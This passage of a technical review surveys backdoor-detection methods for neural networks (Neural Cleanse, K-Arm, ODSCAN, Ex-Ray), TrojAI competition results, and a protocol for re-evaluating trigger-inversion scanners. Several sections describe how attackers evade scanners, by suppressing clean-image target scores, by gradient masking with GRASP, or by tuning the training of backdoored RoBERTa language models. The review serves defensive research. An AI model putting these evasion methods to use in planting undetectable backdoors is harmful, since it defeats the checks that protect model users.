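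The shortened scan fits the time limit better but often drops the target class. In one round 2 model with 14 classes, the scan kept the five classes with the smallest patches after ten steps, and the target class was not among them. Shen and colleagues examined 100 backdoored models from each of the four rounds. After a brief search of every class, the target class had the smallest patch in only 60% to 70% of them. Wang and colleagues tested the shortened scan on a single face recognition model, where it kept the target class.

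A smaller test used VGG16 classifiers for ImageNet, which have 1,000 classes. On seven models with a Trojan Attack backdoor and seven clean ones, Neural Cleanse had an accuracy of 71% and an AUC of 0.82. It took about 61 hours per model.

### What the Purdue team added to the search

K-Arm comes from a team at Purdue and Rutgers universities, which Reese and colleagues list as Purdue-UMass. It keeps Neural Cleanse's mask, pattern and 99% success condition but changes which classes the scanner searches and for how long. It is named after the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player divides a limited number of tries among slot machines, or arms, with unknown payouts. In K-Arm, each arm is a target class or a pair of source and target classes.

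1. Pre-screening removes unlikely arms. A target class stays in the search if the model ranks it among its top 25% of classes for at least 65% of the clean images. Poisoned training teaches the model to associate ordinary pictures with the target class, so the target tends to rank high even without the trigger.
2. A warm-up searches each remaining arm for two short rounds. A round ends when the optimizer finds a smaller working patch than before, or after ten passes over the images.
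3. The main search picks one arm at a time. Seven times out of ten it takes the arm with the best score, which rewards patches that are small or shrinking fast. Otherwise it picks at random, so a target that starts slowly still gets a chance.
4. For a pair of classes, the scanner also searches in the opposite direction and compares the two patches.
5. The model counts as backdoored if the smallest mask norm is below a fixed threshold, which was 300 for every TrojAI model.

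Anyone who reimplements the score in the third step should check its sign. The printed formula subtracts the size of the first patch from the size of the current one, so the result is negative when the patch has shrunk. This would penalize the arms that, according to the text, the score rewards.

In rounds 2 to 4, pre-screening cut the basic K-Arm's average scan time from 1,773 to 138 seconds and hardly changed its accuracy. Adding the comparison in both directions raised the AUC by 10 to 13 points. It also raised the average time to 278 seconds, but the full version was still about six times as fast as the basic one.

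On the hidden models, K-Arm had AUCs of 0.90 or 0.91 in all four rounds and ranked first or second by loss. Shen and colleagues write in their introduction that it met every round's target, but their results show that it narrowly missed in round 2, with a loss of 0.35 against a target of 0.348. In about 10% of the backdoored models they followed, the target class never got the smallest patch, however long the search ran.

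Pre-screening also detected the input-aware attack (IAD), which Neural Cleanse had missed in all 80 models of the BAN tests. With a slightly stricter setting, its ranking of classes on clean images identified all four backdoored CIFAR-10 models and all four backdoored traffic-sign models, with no false alarms on four clean models for each dataset. These detections did not use trigger inversion, and 16 models are too few to establish a detection rate.

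An attacker who knows about pre-screening can train the model to lower the target label's score on clean images. Shen and colleagues tried this on ten CIFAR-10 models and found that it made backdoors harder to detect but substantially reduced accuracy. At a moderate strength, K-Arm's detection rate fell from 100% to 70% and model accuracy from 80.0% to 71.4%. At a higher strength, detection fell to 40% and accuracy to 65.5%.

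The same team built ODSCAN for object detectors, which locate several objects in one picture. Scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse needed about 50 hours per model in round 10, where the limit was 10 minutes. ODSCAN restricts the search to polygons, focuses on the parts of the picture where the model responds most, and finishes in a few hundred seconds. Purdue's AUCs were 0.96 in round 10 and 0.93 in round 13.

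### Natural trojans

Reese and colleagues use the term natural trojans for the trigger-like shortcuts that clean models learn from ordinary data. In one clean round 4 model, a small patch that resembled the symbol on one traffic sign made the model classify a similar sign as that one. Neural Cleanse and ABS both reported this model as backdoored.

K-Arm addresses such cases by comparing the patch sizes needed in both directions. If two signs differ only in a small symbol, a small patch can turn either into the other. A planted backdoor usually works in one direction, and the reverse takes a much larger patch. An attacker could try to defeat the comparison by planting a second trigger for the opposite direction.

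Shen and colleagues compare directions only for pairs of classes because they consider this confusion rare for patches that work on every class. But the wing-shaped patches in the ABS experiment and the airplane-shaped one that Lukas and Kerschbaum found worked on every class.

Ex-Ray, another method from the Purdue team, finds the smallest set of neurons in a layer whose activations, when swapped between images of two classes, also swap the model's predictions. Those neurons represent the ordinary differences between the classes. Ex-Ray then does the same for images with and without the recovered trigger. If the two sets of neurons largely overlap, it treats the trigger as natural. Reese and colleagues report that this improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and that of ABS by 17% to 41%.

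These weaknesses were common in round 2, whose models had no adversarial training. False alarms remained a major problem throughout the programme, so NIST tried to make its models as accurate and as resistant to adversarial changes as it reasonably could, and held back those that were not accurate enough. Downloaded models may not have been trained or screened this way, so scanners could raise more false alarms on them than in the competition.

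Researchers also disagree about what should count as a false alarm. Shen and colleagues argue that natural features are unavoidable and that a model should not be blamed for them. Reese and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit a natural trojan just like a planted one. The patch on the traffic sign is a false alarm if the user wants to know whether a supplier tampered with the model, but a correct warning if the user wants to know whether a sticker could fool the model.

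### What makes a backdoor hard to detect

The Indiana University team studied this question mathematically. They treat ordinary classification and the backdoor as two tasks, each with its own probability distribution over images and labels, and measure the distance d between them. The closer the two tasks are, the harder the backdoor should be to detect. They derive these bounds:

(β/Z − (1 − Δ)/κ)·P ≤ d ≤ (β/Z)·P

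- P is the probability of drawing an image on which the trigger would work.
- β sets how common the stamped versions of those images are in the backdoor task.
- κ is how many times more common the images are without the trigger than with it in ordinary data.
- Δ measures how much the two tasks disagree about the labels of stamped images.
- Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

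The bounds hold when κβ is at least 1. If the trigger almost never occurs in ordinary data, κ is very large, the two bounds meet, and the distance becomes βP/(1 + βP). With β = 0.1, a trigger that works on every class has P = 1 and a distance of 0.091. If it works on only one of ten equally common classes, P is 0.1 and the distance is 0.0099, about nine times smaller.

A trigger that still works after small changes affects more inputs and so raises P. This fits the TrojanZoo results, where Neural Cleanse could not find the ESB trigger, which stops working after slight noise. However, the theory gives a distance, and converting that into a particular scanner's detection rate would take an experiment.

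NIST also looked at which models the submitted detectors got wrong. For each detector that did well in a round, the analysts trained a decision tree to predict its mistakes from facts about the models, such as architecture, number of classes and type of trigger. They then calculated how much each fact contributed to the predictions. The results for the two later image classification rounds differ considerably.

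| Factor | Round 4: 14 detectors, 2 teams | Round 11: 96 detectors, 6 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Shifts accuracy by 0.5 points | Little effect overall, large for some teams |
| Number of classes | Purdue more affected by low numbers, SRI by high ones | 76% correct below 15 classes, 87% above |
| Accuracy of the scanned model | Less accurate models harder | More accurate models harder |
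| Trigger | One trigger harder than two for Purdue | Detection over 20 points lower without a filter trigger |

The finding that filters are easier to detect is surprising, since TABOR caught only 25% of models with a filter trigger in the FeatureRE tests. One likely reason is that many of the round 11 detectors did not look for a patch. A filter changes the whole image and may leave a stronger trace in the weights. Filters may therefore be easier for these detectors to catch, but not for Neural Cleanse.

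The effect of architecture also varied between teams, although it was small on average. The Perspecta-IUB team's detectors correctly classified 95% of ResNet50 models but only 67% of MobileNetV2 models, so the average would mislead a user with a MobileNet.

In round 4, the share of images with the trigger had one of the largest effects, shifting accuracy by 8.4 points. But Reese and colleagues contradict themselves about the direction of this effect. In their discussion, they describe detection as harder when more images carry the trigger, while in their conclusion they list lower shares among the difficult cases. These statements don't settle whether a higher poisoning ratio helps a scanner, and BackdoorBench also left that question open.

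The evidence is strongest for the number of classes. In round 13 too, verdicts on object detectors with fewer than six classes were correct less often, at 73% compared with 83% for the rest. But these are correlations in a small sample. The analysts estimate that the factors chosen for round 4 allow about 900 million different models, and they had about 300.

### How far trigger inversion succeeded

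Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition and report that it performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds. They list results for 17 rounds, which range from image classification to language models.

That list is a little generous because it includes two perfect AUCs from the SRI team for software agents that move through a simulated world. The method the team describes for those rounds measures how strongly an agent's decisions depend on each part of its input, and the team says it does not explicitly invert a trigger. For image classifiers, the evidence is strong in rounds 1 to 4 and weaker in round 11.

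The limits they describe match Neural Cleanse's failures in other benchmarks. Trigger inversion assumes that the trigger is consistent and small, at least in the network's internal features. It takes a lot of computing time, and it can work poorly when several triggers lead to the same class or when the trigger looks like ordinary data. Research within the programme also produced an attack, GRASP, that changes how the model responds near triggered inputs so that gradients no longer lead the search to the trigger.

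Reese and colleagues found that inversion worked better on models trained from scratch, while weight analysis suited models fine-tuned from a known original, because a detector can examine how the weights changed. NIST trained the image classifiers in its early rounds from scratch, so detectors had no original to compare them with. Many models on public sites are fine-tuned copies, and a user who can get the original can make that comparison.

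### Overfitting and unfamiliar models

NIST tested how well detectors transferred by running those submitted to rounds 2, 3 and 4 on the models from the other two rounds. Purdue's round 2 detectors did well on their own round, badly on round 3 (though slightly better than others), and poorly on round 4. None of Purdue's round 3 detectors transferred well to round 4. Its round 4 detectors did well on round 2 models and reasonably well on round 3 models. SRI's round 4 detectors did well only on round 4.

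The transfer charts show cross-entropy loss, so some of the decline may come from poor calibration. A detector can rank unfamiliar models correctly even when its probabilities are off. But a user who scans only one model has no others to rank it against and must rely on the threshold, so poor calibration would affect that user as much as poor ranking.

Detectors also overfitted within a round. In round 4, three of Purdue's early submissions did very well on the published models but poorly on both hidden sets. The next submission did worse on the published models but better on the hidden sets, and the team met the target. Scores on the test set were not noticeably better than on the holdout set, so repeated submissions do not seem to have leaked information about the test set.

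Most teams used each round's published models to train or tune their detectors. SRI's TopoTrigger, for example, recovers several candidate triggers and passes their shape, colour and effect to a trained classifier. Its accuracy rose by about 10% with each tenfold increase in the number of training models. NIST required official entries to include a way to retrain the detector on a new set of similar models.

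K-Arm needs no training, but it still depends on labelled models. Shen and colleagues tried five values for its size threshold on 20 clean and 20 backdoored models from round 2. K-Arm's mask has separate values for each colour channel, so a norm of 300 corresponds to about 100 opaque pixels. That is a tenth of a 32×32 image, and many clean classes could have a patch that small. Shen and colleagues used 350 for ImageNet.

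Developers who reached an AUC of 0.9 in TrojAI had therefore adjusted their detector using dozens or hundreds of labelled models of the same kind. Someone with a single downloaded model has no such collection unless they train the models themselves. Even if a detector kept its accuracy, most of its alarms could be false where backdoors are rare, as in the earlier screening example.

NIST also wanted to run the older detectors on the round 11 models, which would have tested them on architectures and triggers that appeared 18 months later. The detectors it tried could not load the new models because PyTorch had changed.

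## Running a re-evaluation and tracing the cause of a low detection rate

A rerun may detect fewer backdoors than the original paper because of a coding error, a weak backdoor, an unfinished search, a badly chosen threshold or a real limit of the method. An experimenter who planted the backdoors can tell these causes apart by using what they know the scanner should have found. Checking for the causes is easier in a fixed order, starting with a model whose right answer is already public.

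### Reproducing a published model

The public code for Neural Cleanse comes with a backdoored traffic-sign classifier and the images needed to scan it. Scanning all its classes takes about ten minutes. The expected output is a median norm of 64.47, a spread of 13.24 and an anomaly index of 3.65. Class 33 should be flagged, with a patch norm of 16.1. If the result is very different, something is wrong with the installation or configuration and should be fixed before scanning new models. The code needs old libraries (Keras 2.2.2 and TensorFlow 1.10.1), so it should have its own environment.

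The spread that the outlier script prints already includes the factor of 1.4826, so the anomaly index is (64.47 − 16.12)/13.24 = 3.65. Multiplying the spread by the factor again would give an incorrect index of 2.46. The script also analyses whatever patches it finds in the results folder, so the median and index will be wrong if any classes are missing.

The next step is to run the new implementation on the same model and images and compare the norms class by class. Comparing verdicts is not enough, because two versions of the search can both flag class 33 and still produce different norms for every other class.

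### Confirming that the backdoor works

Unreliable triggers also occur outside BackdoorBench's lightly poisoned BadNets models. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) used BackdoorBench's default settings to train its models. In one of them, a traffic-sign classifier attacked with Blind, the trigger worked on only 53.3% of images and clean accuracy was 57.3%. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports success rates of 48.2% and 1.8% for two clean-label attacks when 10% of the target-class images carried the trigger.

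The experimenter should set the minimum attack success rate before scanning and report how many models fell below it. Wang and colleagues adjusted the poisoning ratio until the trigger worked on more than 95% of images.

It also helps to measure the trigger's success rate separately for each source class. Suppose a trigger always works on eight of nine source classes and never on the ninth. Its overall success rate is 89%, which seems high, but the planted trigger cannot meet the scanner's condition that a patch must move 99% of all images to the target class.

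### Matching clean models

Each group of backdoored models needs clean models trained with the same data, architecture, number of epochs and augmentation. Otherwise the scanner may respond to a training difference unrelated to the backdoor.

Qiu and colleagues found a clear case of this in MNTD, a detector that feeds chosen inputs to a model and passes the outputs to a trained classifier. In the original setup, the clean and backdoored test models all trained for four epochs. When Qiu and colleagues trained the clean CIFAR-10 models for eight, the AUC for one type of attack fell almost to 0.5. These clean models received higher scores, which made them look more like backdoored ones. Nobody seems to have run the same test on Neural Cleanse.

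*LoRA as Oracle* (2026) tests one clean model for every combination of dataset and architecture, which is a good minimum. Its detector falsely flagged about a quarter of them. One clean model per combination is enough to show that false alarms occur, but an experimenter needs many more to estimate the false-alarm rate for any one combination.

### Repeating the scan with several seeds

BackdoorBench used five seeds, but its results don't show whether the differences between runs came from the models or from the scans. A re-evaluation should therefore vary the training seed and the search seed separately.

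An experimenter who scans each model several times needs a rule for combining the results. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) counts a detection if Neural Cleanse identifies the true target class in at least half of the seeds. This is stricter than counting any alarm, but the detection rate then depends on whether the number of seeds is odd or even. If each scan has a 40% chance of identifying the target, a model scanned with five seeds has a 32% chance of being counted as detected, because three scans must succeed. With four seeds, only two must succeed, and the chance rises to 52%.

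Clean models have no true target, so they need a corresponding rule. For example, a clean model could count as a false alarm if at least half of its scans flag any class. Flagging a model after a single alarm in five scans would be a poor choice, because if each scan independently had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the rate per model would rise to 23%.

### Fixing the settings and threshold on separate models

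The final detection rate needs to come from models that were not used to choose the settings, because picking the best-scoring setting tends to overstate its detection rate. Suppose an experimenter tries ten settings on the same 20 backdoored models, and each setting has a true detection rate of 80%. If the results are independent, there is about an even chance that at least one setting detects 19 or more of the 20. In practice, results from the same models would be correlated, which reduces the overstatement but does not remove it.

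The threshold can cause even more trouble. MNTD's code set it at the median score of the test models, which a user with one downloaded model cannot know. Qiu and colleagues used the median score of the training models instead. For the five classifiers they trained on handwritten digits, the thresholds were between −4.69 and −0.36, while the test-set medians were between 1.60 and 17.39. Accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, although the detector had a good AUC.

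The experimenter can either keep Neural Cleanse's threshold of 2 or set a new one from clean models, as long as they fix it before the final test. That test should also include triggers that were not used in tuning. *BEAGLE* (2023) argues that trigger inversion becomes ineffective when the defender does not know the specifics of the attack, and a test on familiar triggers alone would hide this weakness.

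The results should include every run, even those that crashed, ran out of time or found no working patch. If a scanner detects 70 of 100 backdoored models, misses 10 and fails to finish 20, its detection rate is 70%. Leaving out the unfinished scans would raise it to 87.5%.

### Scoring the true trigger

When the scanner misses a backdoor, the experimenter can score both the planted trigger and the patch the search returned under the scanner's objective, ℓ + λ·|m|, and compare the two scores.

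In the earlier ten-class example, a poor search returned a patch with a norm of 50 for the target class, while the clean classes needed 60 to 80. The target's index was 1.97, just too low for an alarm. If the planted trigger is an opaque 4×4 square, its norm is 16. If both the square and the returned patch move more than 99% of the images to the target class, the search has failed, because it missed a patch less than a third as large. The index would have been 5.50 if the search had returned the square.

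Comparing the full objective leads to the same conclusion. With λ at 0.01 and a cross-entropy of 0.04 for both patches, the square scores 0.20 and the recovered patch 0.54. The scores are comparable only if they use the same λ, because its value changes during the search.

Now suppose the attacker blended a pattern over all 1,024 pixels of a 32×32 image at 10% opacity. This trigger's norm is 102.4, larger than that of any clean class. Even a search that recovered it perfectly would not produce an alarm. The index would be 3.26, but the scanner flags only classes whose norm is below the median. If no smaller trigger works, the small-trigger assumption has failed, and a longer search or a better learning rate will not help.

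A smaller trigger may well exist, as it probably did in the Blend models of the BAN tests. The experimenter should look for one in several ways:

- Start the search from the planted trigger, with mask values slightly inside the range from 0 to 1, and let it shrink.
- Start from several random masks and run each search until the norm stops falling.
- Use a different optimizer, such as the one by Tao, which changes pixels directly instead of through a mask.

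If all of these end among the clean norms, that is strong evidence that the assumption has failed, but not proof, since another search might still succeed.

| Result for the target class | Likely point of failure |
|---|---|
| The planted trigger does not work on the images used for the scan | The attack itself, or the preprocessing in the scanner |
| A search from the planted trigger ends well below the clean classes, but the ordinary search does not | The search |
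| Both searches end well below the clean classes, but the index is under 2 | The outlier test |
| Every search ends among or above the clean classes | The small-trigger assumption |

The planted trigger may not meet the 99% condition, as with the original traffic-sign square. The smallest patch that does meet it could then be somewhat larger than 16, so a result of 18 would not show that the search had failed. To make the comparison fair, the experimenter can rerun all classes with a success threshold just below the planted trigger's own rate.

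The clean classes should get the same extra optimization as the target class, because optimizing only the target more carefully would exaggerate the gap between them. A patch found by starting the search from the planted trigger does not count as a detection, because a real user does not have the trigger.

The test is less direct for triggers that no single mask and pattern can describe. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* gives the example of image style changes, and *UNICORN* (2023) describes triggers outside pixel space as a limit of the formulation behind Neural Cleanse. For a colour filter or a warp, the experimenter can still confirm that the trigger works and search for a small patch with the same effect, but the planted trigger has no mask norm to compare with the patch's.

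### Other symptoms

| Symptom | Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner flags a wrong class | That class is easy to reach even in clean models, or the search for the target failed | Stamp the flagged patch on images for a matching clean model, then score the true trigger for the real target |
| The verdict changes with the search seed | The search ends in different local minima, or the index lies close to 2 | Scan one model with at least five seeds and compare the norms for each class |
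| The verdict changes only with the training seed | Some training runs left a weaker backdoor | Compare attack success and the smallest patch found for each model |
| The AUC is high but the scanner raises few alarms | The threshold does not suit these models | Set a threshold on separate clean models and test it on new ones |
| The AUC is fair but the scanner names the wrong target | The scores reflect some other difference between the two groups | Count correct targets separately and check that the models had the same training |
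| No class reaches 99% success | Wrong preprocessing, mislabelled images or too few steps | Pass the true trigger through the scanner's own input code |
| A patch works during the search but not on new images | Too few clean images | Measure success on images that the search did not use |
| All norms are identical | The classification loss does not reach the mask | Compute its gradient without the size penalty |
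| Norms are still falling at the end | The search stopped too early | Extend the search for the target and a few clean classes |

*Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) studied backdoors that activate when someone compresses the model. Neural Cleanse had an AUC above 0.7 in 7 of the paper's 36 attack settings, but it failed to identify the real target class. Someone who looked only at the AUC in those settings might have concluded that the trigger search was working.

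Plotting each part of the loss over time helps reveal an unfinished search. *UNICORN* plots the loss terms and the mask size as separate curves for its own optimization. Plots for the target class and two or three clean classes are usually enough.

A recovered patch that looks nothing like the planted trigger may still use the same backdoor, so it is worth checking which neurons it activates. Wang and colleagues identified the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that mattered most to the backdoor and measured their average activation. On the traffic signs, the average was 43 for clean images, 270 with the recovered patch and 304 with the original trigger. For Trojan Square, where the recovered patch was much smaller than the original trigger and in a different place, the figures were 2.1, 8.1 and 17.1. That patch still activated the backdoor neurons, but only about half as strongly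 as the original trigger.

### How many models to test

For a detection rate p measured on n models, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n). Solving for n gives

n = 1.96²·p(1 − p)/e²,

where e is the desired margin. For a rate of 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.09/0.0025, or about 139 backdoored models.

| Expected rate | Margin | Models needed |
|---|---|---|
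| 90% | ±10 points | 35 |
| 90% | ±5 points | 139 |
| 90% | ±3 points | 385 |
| 95% | ±5 points | 73 |
| 50% | ±5 points | 385 |

The formula is an approximation that becomes less accurate near 0% and 100%, where the Wilson interval works better. If a scanner detects 125 of 139 models, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 94%. With 20 models per attack, a common number in the papers compared here, the margin at a 90% detection rate is about 13 points.

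These numbers refer to separately trained models. Scanning 14 models with ten seeds each produces 140 verdicts, but gives little evidence of how the scanner would do on a fifteenth model.

Measuring the false positive rate requires a separate sample of clean models. If a scanner flags none of 72 clean models, the exact 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate still extends to 5%. Lowering that upper limit to 1% would require 368 clean models with none flagged.

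Comparing two scanners can take fewer models if both scan the same ones, because only the models they disagree on affect the comparison. Suppose scanner A detects 12 models that B misses, and B detects 3 that A misses. If the scanners were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time.

Computing time may be the main limit on the size of a re-evaluation. Pang and colleagues measured 30 minutes per model in TrojanZoo. At that rate, scanning 139 backdoored and 139 clean models takes almost six days on one graphics card, or 29 days with five seeds per model.

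### How many alarms are correct

In the earlier screening example, most alarms were false because backdoors were rare. A more accurate scanner has the same problem. Suppose one model in 100 has a backdoor, and the scanner flags 95% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones. Among 10,000 models, it flags 95 of the 100 with backdoors and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or about 16%, are correct.

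In a benchmark where half the models have backdoors, 95% of the same scanner's alarms would be correct. Most of the benchmarks described so far are close to that balance, so the share of correct alarms measured on them does not apply to a public collection of models.

At this base rate, reducing false alarms increases the share of alarms that are correct far more than catching the last few backdoors does. If the scanner detected every backdoor but still flagged 5% of clean models, 17% of its alarms would be correct. If it kept its detection rate of 95% but flagged only 1% of clean models, 49% would be correct. A detector that flags a quarter of clean models, as the one in *LoRA as Oracle* did, would be right in fewer than 4% of its alarms even if it caught every backdoor.

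A second check can make an alarm more convincing if its errors have different causes from the first check's. With the same error rates and fully independent errors, 78% of the models flagged by both checks would have a backdoor. Rerunning Neural Cleanse with another seed adds much less assurance, because a clean class that is easy to reach stays easy to reach.

A negative result is more informative here. Of the 9,410 models the scanner doesn't flag, only 5 have a backdoor. But 99% of the models were clean before any scan, and the 95% detection rate may not hold against an attacker who planned for the scanner.

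### Varying how intensely the models learned the backdoor

Experimenters usually choose training settings that make an attack work well and quickly. An attacker who wants to avoid detection may choose others. The most direct test of this comes from language models. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, planted backdoors in RoBERTa-base, a small language model, which they trained either to judge the sentiment of sentences or to recognize hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a whole sentence or an unusual sentence structure. They used three levels of training:

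| Training | Poisoning ratio | Learning rate | Training stopped | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | When the trigger worked on 70% of inputs | 74% to 91% |
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | When the trigger worked on 70% of inputs | 75% to 98% |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes over the data | 75% to 100% |

Clean accuracy was 91% to 95% at every level, so ordinary testing would not have distinguished the models. Yan and colleagues then ran three detectors. PICCOLO and DBS search for a trigger in the space where the model represents words, and the third is a classifier trained on statistics of the model's weights. The detectors had caught 69% to 81% of the backdoors in models from round 9 of the TrojAI competition.

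Conservative and aggressive training both made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of the 18 combinations of task, trigger and detector. In the most extreme case, the weight classifier's detection rate on the hate-speech task fell from 100% to 0%. Aggressive training mainly defeated DBS and the weight classifier, and conservative training mainly defeated PICCOLO.

After conservative training, gradients still lead a trigger search towards the trigger, but the trigger barely works. In one case that Yan and colleagues examined, the loss at the true trigger was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training. A search could therefore find the trigger and still reject it. After aggressive training, the model responds to the exact trigger but hardly at all to similar inputs, so the search has no gradient to follow until it is very close to the trigger.

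The loss values are hard to interpret. If a two-class model's trigger works on 70% of inputs, its average cross-entropy can reach 5.0 only if the loss on the remaining inputs averages about 15 or more. The model would have to be extremely confident in the correct class on those inputs. The plotted loss may be on another scale, but the contrast between the two models still supports the explanation.

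This evidence comes from another domain and covers only one architecture. None of the detectors was Neural Cleanse, and all the models had two classes, where its outlier test cannot work. Both mechanisms still have close counterparts in image scans. A weakly learned trigger would need a larger patch to reach 99% success, and an equally exact trigger let TrojanZoo's ESB backdoor evade the search.

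Image models provide some support as well. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) describes an attacker who lowers the learning rate for the poisoned images only. The anomaly index fell, and Neural Cleanse missed half of the backdoored models when that rate was one hundredth of the normal one. Qiu and colleagues found a similar weakness in ABS, which missed backdoors planted with a poisoning ratio of 11%, although their triggers worked on more than 99% of images. To get models that ABS could detect, they poisoned half of the training set.

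A re-evaluation should therefore include at least a weak, a typical and a strong level of training for each attack, and report a detection rate for each level. Splitting 139 models evenly among three levels leaves about 46 per level, which widens the margin of error around a 90% detection rate to about 9 percentage points. The minimum attack success rate also has to be low enough to include the weak group. A 90% minimum would exclude most conservatively trained models like those of Yan and colleagues, although a trigger that works three times out of four may be enough for an attacker.

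### What a reproducible report must state

Scanners called "Neural Cleanse" can use different procedures. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) lists 300 iterations per class, a mask weight of 0.02 and an added penalty that smooths the mask. The search stops once the model's average confidence in the target class reaches 0.99. This version may therefore stop at the first patch that works, while the original method keeps shrinking the patch after that point. As a result, the mask norms from this version may depend more on the starting mask.

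*DF-LoGiT* (2026) also used 300 iterations, but with a mask weight of 0.01, and it scanned only 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Those 100 always included the true target, which a random choice of 100 classes would include only one time in ten. A second version of the scan limited the mask to 2% of the pixels.

Even a precise mask weight can be ambiguous. On a 224×224 image, the sum of the mask's values is 50,176 times their average, so a weight of 0.01 is a heavy penalty on the sum and almost no penalty on the average. A report that others can check should therefore state:

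- the code and its version, every change to it, and the result on a published model;
- the dataset, image size, preprocessing, architecture and number of classes;
- for each attack, the trigger's size and opacity, the target class, the source classes, the poisoning ratio and whether that ratio refers to all images or only to the target class;
- the learning rate, number of passes and stopping rule used to train the clean and backdoored models;
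- clean accuracy and attack success for every model, the minimum required, and the number of models excluded;
- the number of clean images used for the scan and how the experimenter chose them;
- the search's learning rates, number of steps, batch size, starting mask, success threshold and stopping rule;
- the mask weight, how it changes, and whether it multiplies the sum or the average of the mask;
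- which classes the scanner searched, and whether the choice relied on knowing the target;
- the formula for the anomaly index, the threshold, and the separate models used to set it;
- the training and search seeds, and the rule for combining several scans of one model;
- the norm and success rate of the recovered patch for every class, in every run;
- the number of backdoored models flagged, the number with the correct target named, and the number of clean models flagged, each with its total and a confidence interval;
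- all crashes, timeouts and unfinished searches, and how the rates count them;
- the result of the true-trigger test for missed backdoors;
- the hardware, the time per model, and where others can download the models and the raw output.
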